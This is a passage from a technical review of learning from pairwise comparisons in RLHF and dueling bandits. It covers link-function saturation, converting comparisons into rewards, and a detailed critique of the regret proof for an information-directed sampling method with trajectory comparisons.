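In all seven tasks, direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from numerical estimates. The error rates were 17 per cent against 46 for distances between cities, and 40 per cent against 46 for spelling mistakes. Two tasks had no correct answers, so their figures measure disagreement between subjects. Comparing was also faster. The median subject finished the distance task in 84 seconds instead of 305, although part of the saving may come from giving fewer answers, since the comparison version presented the questions in pairs. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one, and so the inequality doesn't apply.

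The figure of 0.337 nats depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the noise in a reading had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the reading would reveal about 0.111 nats, the same as a comparison with the best partner. With even more noise, the comparison would reveal more than the reading.

Collecting more data doesn't change which format is better, because with d items and n answers spread evenly among them, the average squared error per item falls in proportion to d/n for both formats. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the rewards. However, the theory is little help in working out how many comparisons are as informative as one reward. In the 2014 analysis, when qualities lie between −1 and 1 and the comparison noise has a standard deviation of 1, the upper and lower bounds on the error from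 comparisons differ by a factor of more than 500 million. Shah and colleagues advise measuring both noise levels on a few items with known answers.

### Link slope and saturation

The effect of the partner has a simple formula. *Fisher information* measures how precisely an observation locates an unknown number that the learner already knows roughly. For an answer with probability p of one outcome, where p depends on the reward difference Δ, it equals

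(dp/dΔ)² / (p(1 − p)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, p is the logistic function of the reward gap Δ, and its derivative is p(1 − p). The Fisher information about Δ from one comparison is the square of this derivative divided by the variance, p(1 − p), so it also equals p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, 0.105 at a gap of 2, 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.0009 at a gap of 7.

A reading with noise variance v has Fisher information 1/v, so a comparison between equal options is as informative as a reading with a noise standard deviation of 2. At a gap of 5, the equivalent standard deviation is 12. To estimate the difference between an option and a partner of known value with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs 100 readings with unit noise, 400 comparisons if the two are equal, or about 15,000 comparisons if they are 5 apart.

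Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, use an exact version for larger differences. If the true gap is Δ and a candidate reward function predicts Δ′, the KL divergence between the two predicted distributions of answers is

½ · (link slope at some point between Δ and Δ′) · (Δ − Δ′)².

In the example with the partner at −5, each possible gap is 1 away from the middle value of 6, so the formula gives half the slope at 6, or 0.00123, close to the 0.00125 calculated above. A comparison reveals little or nothing if the options are far apart, because the slope is tiny. The same is true if the learner already knows the gap, as when it compares an arm with itself, because all candidates give the same gap and the squared term is zero. A good partner therefore has a reward close to the option's, but the difference is still uncertain.

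Saturation does no harm if the learner only has to choose between the two options being compared, because by then it knows which is better. But it can't learn the size of the reward gap. It needs that size when it compares two good options indirectly, by comparing each with the same poor option, or when an action can lead to several outcomes by chance and it has to average their rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that one answer from a language model often beats another almost every time, so large gaps are common in practice.

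In the theory, saturation appears as a factor of one over the smallest link slope. If rewards lie between −B and B, gaps can reach 2B and this factor grows like exp(2B). For B = 3 it is already 405. Earlier researchers had conjectured that learners from comparisons couldn't avoid such exponential growth, but *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling* presents an algorithm that does. Zhang and colleagues remove the factor from the main term of the regret by their choice of partner. When both options in a duel are nearly the best, their rewards are close and the slope is near its maximum. For rewards that are linear in d features, they obtain a regret of order

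d√(BT) + d²B²/(slope at 2B)²,

up to logarithmic factors. The second term doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms, but it is enormous. With B = 3 and a single feature, the first term overtakes it only after about 700 billion rounds, if one ignores constants and logarithms. The result therefore settles how regret grows in the long run, and says much less about a project that can afford a hundred thousand comparisons.

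### The missing constant

Comparisons do not reveal the overall level of the rewards, even where a reading would. Suppose the learner knows that the option's reward is either 0 or 2, and that the partner's reward is exactly 1 less in both cases. A reading of either reward would reveal 0.337 nats, but the option beats the partner with probability 0.73 in both cases, so the comparison reveals nothing.

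*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives the Fisher information matrix for many options. The entry for two different options is minus p(1 − p) times the share of comparisons between them, and every row adds up to zero, so the data contain no information about a constant added to all rewards. Li and Yan point out that in a language model this constant can also differ between prompts. Comparing two answers to the same prompt therefore never shows whether they are better than the answers to another prompt.

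Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so researchers set it by convention. Shah and colleagues require the scores to sum to zero, and Li and Yan subtract the average reward of a chosen reference policy. The absolute level would still matter for deciding whether either of two answers is good enough to show to a user. In information-directed sampling, the learning target should consist of reward differences or the best policy, because a target that includes the absolute level contains uncertainty that no comparison can remove.

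### Sharing credit among the steps

After a comparison of two whole trajectories, the learner still has to work out which steps account for the answer. Suppose a trajectory has five steps, each with a reward of 0 or 2 independently of the others, and is compared with one whose total reward is known to be 5. One comparison reveals 0.267 nats about the five rewards together but only 0.042 about any one of them. Reward readings at every step would reveal 0.337 nats about each reward, or 1.68 in total.

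The comparison also makes the steps' rewards dependent under the posterior, even though they were independent under the prior. After a win, the probability that the first step was good rises from 0.5 to 0.645. If the learner then finds out that the second step was bad, that probability rises further, to 0.703, because the first step becomes a more likely explanation for the win. The learner therefore can't keep a separate record for each step.

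A good step followed by a bad one has the same total reward as a bad step followed by a good one. To tell the two cases apart, the learner needs comparisons of other trajectories that contain only one of the two steps. Bayesian methods, including Thompson sampling with comparisons, make this distinction by updating the posterior.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

These differences matter less if a learner can convert comparisons into rewards and then use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show how to do this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* and conclude that RLHF is not much harder than reinforcement learning with rewards.

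Their interface sits between the person and an existing algorithm. It first runs a random policy once and keeps the trajectory as a fixed partner. Whenever the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether all reward functions that still fit the data nearly agree on the difference between that trajectory's reward and the partner's. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone. Otherwise, a person compares the two trajectories m times, and the interface inverts the link function to convert the fraction of wins into a reward difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a winning fraction f gives a difference of ln(f/(1 − f)). The interface returns this difference and discards the reward functions that don't fit it. Every returned reward is offset by the same constant, the partner's reward, so the offset is harmless.

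When the interface inverts the link to estimate a reward difference from a winning fraction, any small error in the fraction is divided by the link's slope. A trajectory that wins 88 of 100 comparisons has an estimated reward difference of 1.99, and with 89 wins the estimate would be 2.09. If the true difference is 5, the most likely results are 99 wins, which gives an estimate of 4.6, and 100 wins, which gives an infinite estimate unless the interface imposes a maximum.

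Wang and colleagues assume that the slope is at least α for every possible gap, and prove that the total number of comparisons is of order

d² / (α²g²),

up to logarithms. Here g is the error in the rewards that the existing algorithm tolerates. The number d, called the eluder dimension, is roughly how many well-chosen trajectories determine the reward function. The number of episodes doesn't increase at all.

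Their abstract's claim of "small or no extra costs" therefore depends on what one counts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their result requires 20,000 episodes to find a policy within 0.5 of the best in an MDP with ten states, four actions and five steps. The result assumes that people compare single steps, whose rewards differ by at most 1, so the slope is at least 0.197 and the number of comparisons is about 4 million. Using the smallest slope over all gaps up to 5, the range that whole trajectories can cover, would raise this number to 3.6 billion. People's answers are usually much more expensive than simulated episodes.

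Part of the factor 1/α² probably comes from the proof, which treats the winning fraction as if it were always as noisy as a coin toss. Near saturation the fraction is much less noisy, with a variance of p(1 − p)/m, which equals the slope divided by m. With this variance, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/α, in line with the Fisher information. At a gap of 5, that is a factor of 150 instead of about 22,600. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the global minimum.

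The conversion also requires the learner to know the link function, which Wang and colleagues show with an example. Three final states beat one another with fixed probabilities: the best beats the middle one 70 per cent of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80 per cent of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3 per cent of the time. The logistic link explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and another link explains them equally well with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let one action lead to the best state with probability 0.61 and otherwise to the worst, while a second action always leads to the middle state. Under the logistic link the gamble is worth −0.024 and the learner should avoid it. Under the other link it is worth 0.005 and the learner should take it. (The paper prints the two probabilities of the gamble the other way round, in which case both links would advise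 against it.)

A judge who always prefers the better state causes a similar problem. The judge's answers reveal the order of the three states but not the distances between them, so the learner can't value a gamble between the best and the worst. Randomness in the answers makes each one less reliable, but it also lets the learner infer the size of a difference.

The conversion also leaves the credit problem unsolved. Most algorithms expect a reward at each step, so either people have to compare single steps or the learner needs an algorithm that accepts one reward per trajectory. If preferences contain cycles, there are no underlying rewards to recover, so Wang and colleagues turn the problem into a game between two players. They also consider asking people to rank K trajectories at once. By their calculation, this divides the number of questions by up to K, but they assume that one person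 ranks several copies of the same two items independently, which they admit is improbable.

The conversion has a further drawback for information-directed sampling, because the interface fixes the partner in advance and the partner largely determines what an answer reveals. The partner is a trajectory from a random policy, so its gap to the learner tends to grow as the learner improves, and the comparisons become less informative. Li and Yan show that a poor fixed partner can slow learning badly. An exploration rule that receives only the converted rewards can't correct this, and it has no information about whether a reward took one question or ten thousand.

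### Turning comparisons into gradients

Another conversion avoids distant partners. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) considers decisions made up of d adjustable numbers, such as the settings that control how a language model picks words. Each decision w has a loss, which may change from round to round but is always a convex function of w. Many algorithms for such problems need only the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

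The learner draws a random direction U of length 1 and has a person compare w + δU with w − δU, where δ is a small distance. With o = 1 if the person prefers the first point and o = −1 otherwise, its estimate of the gradient is

−(d / (2γδ)) · o · U.

The constant γ is the rate at which the average of o changes with the difference in loss near zero. For the Bradley–Terry model it is 0.5, twice the link slope at zero, because the answers are coded as 1 and −1. Close to w, the average answer is proportional to the slope of the loss along U, and averaging over all directions recovers the gradient, apart from a bias proportional to δ. Because the two points are always close together, only the link slope at zero affects the size of the estimate.

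The gradient estimate from a comparison is noisy. With ten numbers to adjust and δ = 0.1, every estimate has a length of 100, even if the true gradient is no longer than 1. A learner that saw the exact losses at both points could form an estimate no longer than 10. A smaller δ reduces the bias but makes the comparison estimate longer, because the answer is plus or minus one however small the difference in loss. In this example, the better point wins at most 55 per cent of the time, and the answer gives at most 0.005 nats of information about which point is better.

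One part of the regret grows like √T/δ and another like δT. Choosing δ proportional to T^(−1/4) gives the best growth rate for their sum, which is of order T^(3/4). Existing methods that observe one numerical loss per round have regret of order √T. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret to 0.01 takes a hundred million comparisons, compared with ten thousand numerical losses. If the losses are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that their curvature has an upper limit and a positive lower limit, a refined version of the method recovers the √T rate up to a logarithmic factor.

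Convexity makes such local steps sufficient, because a learner that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck away from the best decision. Choosing among policies in an unknown MDP generally isn't a convex problem. The better policy may be nothing like the current one, as with the diner's second restaurant, and the learner still has to decide which distant alternatives are worth comparing.

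## Information-directed sampling with trajectory comparisons

The conversions in the previous section let an ordinary algorithm learn from comparisons, but that algorithm can't account for how much an answer is likely to reveal. Qi and colleagues try to build comparisons into information-directed sampling. In their model, the transitions and rewards are both unknown, and a person's answers are the only evidence about the rewards. They give two algorithms and prove regret bounds for both, but report no experiments.

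### An objective with unseen rewards

In each episode, the learner picks the policy π that maximises

E[V(π)] + (λ/2) · I(χ; both trajectories, the answer, the rewards at every step).

The learner computes both terms from its current posterior, and χ is again the learning target. Hao and Lattimore's regularised rule has the same additive form, with λ in place of λ/2. Qi and colleagues use a new list of observations, calculating the information as if the learner will see both trajectories, the answer and the rewards, although it never sees the rewards.

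This can make a large difference. In the earlier example of an option worth 0 or 2, the objective counts at least the 0.337 nats that a reading would provide, even if the partner is worth −5 and the comparison provides only 0.00125 nats.

The posterior uses only what the learner has observed, and it has separate parts for transitions and rewards. For transitions, the learner multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probability of every recorded move between states under that candidate. For rewards, it multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the Bradley–Terry probability of every recorded answer. Suppose one candidate reward function scores the new trajectory the same as its partner, another scores it 2 higher, and the learner considers the two candidates equally likely. If the new trajectory wins, the learner multiplies their weights by 0.5 and 0.881, so the probability of the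 second rises to 0.64.

The transition update uses only the learned policy's trajectory. The partner's trajectory comes from the same environment and is equally good evidence, so the algorithm discards half of the transitions it observes. A practitioner could include them with almost no extra work.

### A fixed partner

The user supplies a baseline policy at the start, and the partner's trajectory always comes from that policy. The learner therefore optimises over one policy instead of a pair, which is much easier. Qi and colleagues give no advice on choosing the baseline. Their bounds don't depend on it, so the guarantee is the same whether the baseline is close to the learned policy or loses to it almost every time. However, Li and Yan found that a poor fixed partner can slow learning badly.

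The regret formula also omits the baseline's losses and counts only those of the learned policy. If the baseline earns 1 less per episode than the best policy, running it for a million episodes loses a million units of reward, none of which counts as regret. The usual definition for dueling bandits averages the losses of both options, so the baseline alone would make regret grow in proportion to T. Omitting the baseline is reasonable if a paid annotator reads answers that no user will ever see. It is harder to defend in medicine, which Qi and colleagues mention as an application, because a patient would receive the baseline treatment.

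### A distance based on logarithms

For large problems, the learning target is a surrogate environment. Like Hao and Lattimore, Qi and colleagues divide the possible environments into cells with a tolerance of ε. Their surrogate is the posterior average of all environments in the cell that contains the true one. The surrogate changes between episodes as the posterior changes, but the cells stay the same.

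To build the cells, they introduce a new measure of how far apart two environments are, the ℓg-distance. For transition probabilities P and Q, it is

ℓg(P, Q) = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of the average of |log(P(s′ | s, a)/Q(s′ | s, a))| over next states s′.

For rewards, the average is over the possible values between 0 and 1. With two possible next states, the distance between a 60/40 split and a 50/50 split is 0.20. The distance between a 99.9/0.1 split and a 99/1 split is 1.16, although each probability differs by less than one percentage point, because the rarer move is ten times as likely under one split as under the other. The distance can be infinite if a move is possible in one environment and impossible in the other. Qi and colleagues therefore assume that every nonzero probability exceeds some minimum β, and that a finite number of cells is enough.

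The ℓg-distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, whereas KL divergence has neither property. The more common ℓ1-distance, the sum of absolute differences, also has both properties, but tenfold differences in small probabilities barely affect it. KL divergence is sensitive to such differences, so two environments can be close in ℓ1-distance and still lead to quite different information bonuses. Environments that are close in ℓg-distance have similar bonuses, and the second algorithm depends on this.

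### A bonus at every step

Qi and colleagues call the second algorithm Approximate-IDS. It avoids constructing the surrogate by using the whole environment as the target, and it leaves the partner's trajectory and the person's answer out of the information term. What remains is a sum over the steps of the learned policy's trajectory, so the learner can add each part to the reward of its step:

r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + (λ/2) · E[KL(P ‖ P̄) + KL(R ‖ R̄)].

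The first KL term is the bonus from regularised IDS. The second is the corresponding bonus for rewards, where R is the distribution of the reward at that step and R̄ is its posterior mean. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can again find the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers often use to train language models.

The information from an answer about whole trajectories doesn't split into steps in this way. Approximate-IDS avoids this problem by treating the rewards as visible. Qi and colleagues justify leaving out the answer by arguing that it can be disregarded once the trajectories and rewards are given. That would be reasonable if the learner saw the rewards, but the answer is its only evidence about them. The bonus therefore leaves out the evidence that the learner will get and includes rewards that it won't see.

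The bonus still makes some sense as a measure of uncertainty. It is large for actions whose rewards the learner knows little about, and it shrinks if later answers settle those rewards. But it can't distinguish between two equally uncertain actions when a comparison would settle the reward of one and reveal almost nothing about the other.

In some cases the reward part never fades. The Bradley–Terry probabilities in this model depend on average rewards, so the answers carry no information about how widely an action's reward varies. Suppose the reward is either uniform between 0 and 1 or has a density three times as high in the middle half of that range as outside it. Both distributions have an average of 0.5, so if they are equally likely at first, they remain so, and the KL term for the reward stays at 0.034 nats. For λ above about 60, the resulting bonus exceeds the largest reward that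 a single step can give. The learner would then have a permanent incentive to take the action to find out which distribution is correct, although it can't find this out and doesn't need to know. A user can prevent this with a prior in which only the average rewards are uncertain.

### The bounds

The main theorem says that for large enough T, the Bayesian regret of the first algorithm is at most

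α√(T · H · log K) + Tε + T₀.

K is the number of cells, and α is the amount by which the value of the best policy can vary between states plus the range of the one-step reward, so α is at most H + 1. T₀ is a number of episodes that Qi and colleagues say doesn't depend on T but otherwise leave unspecified. With ε = 1/T, the bound is of order H^(3/2)√(T log K). Approximate-IDS has a bound of the same order, with a constant √2 times as large.

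For a tabular MDP with S states and A actions, log K is of order SAH, so regret is of order H²√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors. A second special case covers transitions and rewards that are linear in d known features. With H = 1, it applies to the contextual dueling bandit, the usual model of RLHF for chatbots.

In the MDP used earlier, with ten states, four actions and five steps, the tabular bound drops below the largest possible loss after about 75,000 episodes if T₀ is zero. Hao and Lattimore's surrogate bound took 1.4 million episodes to do so.

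The guarantee for Approximate-IDS in tabular problems is weaker than the matching orders suggest. For the first algorithm, Qi and colleagues group environments into cells by the values they lead to, so each combination of state, action and step needs only a few numbers. Approximate-IDS needs cells that are small in ℓg-distance, and these have to fix the probability of every next state. Counting free parameters then gives a log K of order S²AH instead of SAH, which makes the regret bound larger by a factor of √S, or about 3 with ten states. A surrogate is also supposed to keep the learner from counting information about transitions that don't affect which policy is best, but here the learner counts it again.

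Qi and colleagues also say their rate is better than that of the Thompson sampling method in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024). They concede that the two rates are not directly comparable, because their bound is on regret averaged over a prior, while Wu and Sun bound the regret in each environment and also limit the number of questions.

### What posterior consistency requires

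All of these bounds assume posterior consistency, which means that the learner's posterior concentrates on the true environment as data accumulate. Exploration is supposed to bring this about, so assuming it takes part of the problem for granted. A learner that stops trying an action too early will not satisfy the assumption, and Qi and colleagues don't prove that their own learner satisfies it.

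Some priors violate the assumption however the learner explores. Every trajectory contains exactly one action at each of the H steps, so comparisons can't detect a constant added to all the rewards at any one step. These H constants don't affect which policy is best, so it would probably be enough to assume that the learner eventually finds the rewards apart from the constants. But the assumption as stated excludes any prior in which the constants are uncertain, as well as priors like the one above with an unknown spread.

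### A smaller bound from less informative data

The most surprising claim is that the tabular bound for comparisons is better than the one for visible rewards. The new rate is smaller than that of surrogate IDS by a factor of √(SA), which is about 6 in the MDP with ten states. Yet Hao and Lattimore's learner knows the reward function, so it could generate the comparisons itself by tossing a coin weighted according to the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons therefore can't make the problem easier, and the improvement must come from the assumptions or the proof.

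Qi and colleagues attribute it to a technique that Moradipari and colleagues developed in 2023 for Thompson sampling with visible rewards. Let p be the probability that the best policy visits a particular state and takes a particular action there at a particular step. The learner doesn't know the best policy, so p is uncertain. In slightly simplified form, the proof shows that the information ratio of Thompson sampling is at most ½(H + 1)² · N, where

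N = Σ E[p²] / E[p], summed over all states, actions and steps.

Since p is at most 1, p² is at most p, so N is at most SAH. This bound gives the same rate as Hao and Lattimore's. If the learner knew the environment, p would be a fixed number and each term would equal p. These probabilities sum to 1 at every step, so N would equal H. Qi and colleagues argue that posterior consistency brings N down towards H, and that N stays below about 2H after T₀ episodes. That removes a factor of SA from the ratio and √(SA) from the regret. The argument does not depend on comparisons, so if it is correct, it improves the bound for visible rewards by just as much.

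N does not approach 1 in general, as the diner's choice between two restaurants shows. Let q be the probability that the new restaurant is the better one. The best policy visits it with probability p = 1 if it is better and p = 0 otherwise. E[p²] and E[p] then both equal q, so their ratio is 1 whether q is a half or one in a million. The ratio is also 1 for the familiar restaurant, so N stays at 2. With a hundred restaurants, N stays at 100 as long as each has some chance, however small, of being the best.

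The proof wrongly treats a probability that tends to zero as if it reached zero. Qi and colleagues divide the state–action pairs into those that the best policy might still visit and those that it certainly doesn't. They claim that each pair the true best policy avoids eventually moves into the second group. With most priors, however, the posterior probability that the best policy visits such a pair falls but never reaches zero, so the pair stays in the first group and contributes its full term to N. Moradipari and colleagues had assumed that almost all optimal policies visit almost all state–action pairs, which would avoid this difficulty. Qi and colleagues present removing that assumption as an advance. The assumption is unrealistic, since the best policy in a bandit usually takes only one action, but without it this step needs a different proof.

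T₀ would be a problem even if the limit were correct. The theorem behind it guarantees that the posterior converges but gives no rate. N falls to 2H only when the learner is already fairly sure where the best policy goes, so T₀ would cover most of the period in which it has something important to learn. The claim that T₀ doesn't depend on T is also doubtful. The recommended λ grows with the square root of T, and λ affects which policies the learner tries and therefore what data it collects. Each λ may have a suitable T₀, but the proof doesn't show that a single T₀ works for every λ.

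### Counting the same information repeatedly

The other serious difficulty does come from the comparisons. Proofs of bounds of this type all need a limit on the total information that the learner gains over T episodes. Qi and colleagues derive this limit in a single line, equation (A.7) in version 3 of the paper. As in the earlier proof for surrogates, the information about the surrogate is at most the information about ζ, the number of the cell that contains the true environment. They then equate the information gained about ζ, summed over all episodes, with the mutual information between ζ and the recorded history, which can't exceed the entropy of ζ and is therefore at most log K.

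The middle equation is wrong. Each gain in the sum includes what the unseen rewards would reveal, but the recorded history contains only trajectories and answers. The chain rule lets us add gains if each one is conditioned on everything that came before. In episode 2, the learner's posterior accounts for the trajectories and the answer from episode 1 but not for the rewards, which the learner never saw. The sum therefore counts a second time what those rewards would have revealed, and it can do so again in every later episode.

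If the person answers by tossing a fair coin, for example, the learner learns nothing about the rewards, and its posterior for them never changes. Observing the rewards would give the same positive amount of information in every episode, so the sum grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds log K, its supposed limit. Qi and colleagues point out that posterior consistency excludes this judge. But the same overcounting occurs, to a smaller degree, with every judge whose answers reveal less than the rewards would.

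A one-dimensional approximation shows how much. Suppose the learner wants to know a single reward, its prior is a normal distribution with variance 1, and a reading of the reward would have noise with variance 1. Treat each comparison as a much noisier reading, with the Fisher information of a Bradley–Terry comparison, which equals the link slope s. After n comparisons the posterior variance is

1/(1 + ns).

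The learner has then received ½ log(1 + ns) nats. In the next episode, the sum grows by the value of a full reading, ½ log(1 + 1/(1 + ns)), but the learner gets only ½ log(1 + s/(1 + ns)) from a comparison, which is smaller by a factor of about 1/s once the variance is small. The totals after 1,000 episodes are as follows.

| Reward gap to the partner | Link slope | Nats received | Nats counted | Counted ÷ received |
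|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 2.3 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1.0 | 129 | 127 |

The sum counts more information when the comparisons reveal less, because the posterior stays wide and every unseen reward would still be informative. As the number of episodes grows, the last column approaches 1/s, which is 4, 9.5 and 150 for the three gaps.

If the proof counts information from rewards the learner never sees, the information ratio is small, but the total information is not bounded by log K. Counting only what the learner sees limits the total to log K but raises the bound on the ratio by a factor of about 1/s. The bound rises because the same information is the ratio's denominator, and the proof uses Pinsker's inequality to convert errors in the predicted rewards into the information that reward readings would provide, whereas a comparison provides about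 s times as much.

Since regret depends on the square root of the ratio times the total, either way of counting adds a factor of about √(1/s) to the part of the bound that concerns rewards. The total rewards of two trajectories of H steps can differ by as much as H. At the smallest slope this allows, the factor is 12 for H = 5, 148 for H = 10 and about 22,000 for H = 20. If the factor applied to the whole bound in the MDP with ten states and five steps, the bound would drop below the largest possible loss only after about 15 million episodes, instead of 75,000. This is a worst case, because the gap in total reward will not always be 5, but with a weak baseline the gap tends to widen as the learned policy improves.

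Treating a comparison as a noisy reading of a single reward is crude and doesn't give a corrected theorem, but it is enough to show that log K can't bound the sum in (A.7). A differently numbered version of the paper has the same line, and neither version adds a term for the unseen rewards. The proof for Approximate-IDS uses the same line to bound its total bonus, so it has the same gap.

Approximate-IDS also counts some information twice within a single episode. Suppose the learner knows from earlier comparisons that two steps together earn 1, but doesn't know which of them earns it. Seeing the reward of either step would reveal the answer, a gain of 0.69 nats. The bonus adds 0.69 for each step, or 1.39 in total. Qi and colleagues assume an independent prior, and the sum would be exact if the posterior also treated the steps as independent. But answers about whole trajectories make the rewards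 of different steps dependent, as the earlier calculation with five steps showed. The overcount within an episode is at most a factor of H.

### The claim about the link function

Unlike earlier bounds for learning from comparisons, the bound of Qi and colleagues doesn't contain the smallest slope of the link function. They explain that posterior consistency already implies the condition the link function must satisfy, because the learner can identify the true rewards only if better trajectories win more often.

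The explanation doesn't distinguish whether the learner finds the rewards from how long it takes. Consistency holds for any positive slope, but when the compared rewards differ by 10, the learner needs about 5,500 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision as when they are equal. So the slope would affect T₀ even if the rest of the proof were sound. The overcounting shows that the slope belongs in the leading term as well.

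Comparing two judges leads to the same conclusion. Suppose one person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and another person reacts only a tenth as strongly to reward differences. When two options are nearly equal, each answer from the second person provides a hundredth of the Fisher information, so the learner needs a hundred times as many answers to tell which option is better. Until then, it will inevitably choose the worse option some of the time. A useful bound must therefore be larger for the second person, but this bound has the same leading term for both.

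The proof uses the person's answers only through the consistency assumption. The steps that bound the information ratio drop the information from the answer, which is valid because mutual information is never negative, and rely on the unseen rewards instead.

### Transitions are still observed

These objections about unseen rewards don't apply to the transitions, because the learner sees every state it passes through and updates its posterior accordingly. It carries what it learns about the transitions in one episode into the next, so the chain rule applies as it does with visible rewards. The total information gained about the transitions therefore can't exceed the learner's initial uncertainty about them.

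Given the two trajectories, the answer to a comparison depends only on the rewards, so it doesn't change the posterior for the transitions. If the transitions at different steps are independent under the prior, they therefore remain independent under the posterior. Hao and Lattimore's argument for the term KL(P ‖ P̄) still holds in Approximate-IDS, but no such argument supports the term KL(R ‖ R̄).

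How useful the transition term is depends on what the learner doesn't know. A robot learning a new movement from a person's preferences may have to find out both how its body responds and what the person likes, and the transition term helps with the first. A language model that writes an answer word by word has nothing to learn about transitions, because the next state is the text so far plus one more word. KL(P ‖ P̄) is then zero, so Approximate-IDS explores only through its reward term.

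## Treating comparisons as indirect observations of reward

Qi and colleagues value a comparison as if it also showed the learner the rewards. An older line of work counts only the signal the learner actually receives. This work is part of *partial monitoring*, the theory of decisions in which the signal an action returns differs from the reward it earns. For example, a shop offers a product at 1, 2 or 3 dollars and sees only whether the customer buys. If a customer who would have paid 3 dollars buys at 1, the shop loses 2 dollars without finding out. But it knows how prices, sales and losses are related, so it can work out the best price from sales at several prices.

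A duel has the same structure, because the learner earns the rewards of both options and observes only a function of their difference. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) adapted IDS to such problems and included duels among its examples.

### One vector for the reward, another for the signal

In their model, θ is a list of d unknown numbers. Every action a has a known vector φ_a, and its reward is φ_a · θ. A known matrix M_a determines the signal:

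y = M_a θ + noise.

In an ordinary linear bandit, the reward and the signal use the same vector. Here they can differ, and an action with M_a = 0 earns a reward but returns no signal about it.

When the learner duels two options with feature vectors x₁ and x₂, it earns (x₁ + x₂) · θ/2 and observes (x₁ − x₂) · θ plus noise. The journal version, *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023), adds the two rewards instead of averaging them, which only doubles the regret.

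The information gain of a duel is

½ log(1 + (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂)),

where V is a matrix that summarises all the earlier duels. If the prior and the noise are normal, this is exactly the mutual information between θ and the signal. Chen's formula for visible rewards looks the same, with the features of one action in place of the difference. When an option meets itself, the difference is zero and so is the gain.

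The gains in successive rounds add up to half the total increase in log det V, which for d features is at most of order d log T after T rounds. This step fails for Qi and colleagues because their sum includes unseen rewards. The calculation also doesn't depend on the overall level of the rewards. If three options have separate unknown rewards, their differences span only two dimensions, so the bound on the total information uses two dimensions instead of three.

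This version of IDS needs no prior. The learner uses the signals so far to calculate a region that contains θ with high probability. It then sets the regret of each action to the largest value that any θ in the region allows, and minimises the squared regret divided by the information gain, as before.

### A duel among three options

Suppose the learner knows that option A has a reward of 0 and option C has a reward of −2. Its belief about B's reward is a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses average regret under this belief instead of the largest plausible regret. The better of A and B has an average reward of 0.198.

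| Duel | Expected regret | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0.198 | 0 |
| A against B | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| B against B | 0.698 | 0 |
| A against C | 1.198 | 0 |
| B against C | 1.448 | 0.347 |

Only duels between B and another option give any information. B against C gives as much information as B against A but has more than three times the regret, so IDS never chooses it. The earlier formula a/(c − a) gives a probability of 0.198/0.25, or 0.79, that IDS compares A with B. Otherwise, IDS compares A with itself.

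Comparing A with itself incurs no regret if A is the best option, but it gives no information about whether B is better. Each duel between A and B adds 0.25 more regret on average, half the expected difference between the two. Suppose the learner has held 24 such duels and its estimate for B is still −0.5. The variance is then 0.04, the expected regret of comparing A with itself has fallen to 0.0004, and IDS selects another duel with B only about once in 620 rounds.

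Optimism and Thompson sampling both fail here if they treat each pair as a single action. Whatever the true rewards are, no pair earns more than its better option would earn if paired with itself. An optimistic learner therefore always finds that some option paired with itself has the highest possible reward. Thompson sampling draws one set of rewards and pairs the best option under those rewards with itself. Comparing an option with itself gives no information about the rewards, so both learners can keep losing the same amount in every round.

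With 100 options, there are 10,000 ordered pairs and about 50 million ways to mix two of those pairs. Kirschner and colleagues avoid checking every mixture by fixing the pair with the smallest estimated regret and searching for the best second pair to mix with it. The resulting ratio is at most a third larger than the minimum.

The information gain formula also has a weakness, because it counts everything the learner could find out about θ, including differences that don't affect which option is best. Kirschner and colleagues offer an alternative, the *directed* information gain, which counts only what the signal reveals about the most uncertain difference between options that might still be best. Both versions give regret bounds of the same order.

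### When learning is cheap enough

How quickly regret must grow depends on two conditions. A problem is *globally observable* if the learner can work out the reward difference between any two actions that could be best by combining signals from the available actions. In the linear model, this means that φ_a − φ_b is a weighted sum of the rows of the matrices M. The problem is *locally observable* if the learner can do so with actions that are still plausible choices, or that at least incur no more regret than such choices might.

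Duels satisfy the stronger condition. The potentially best actions are the options paired with themselves. Dueling A against B returns the difference in reward between A against A and B against B, plus noise. The reward of A against B also lies midway between the other two, so this duel can't give up more reward than the worse of them. If A and B are nearly equal, it gives up almost none.

Now suppose the learner can compare A with C and B with C, but not A with B. It can still find the difference between A and B by subtracting, so the problem is globally observable. But each comparison with C adds about 1 to the regret, no matter how close A and B are.

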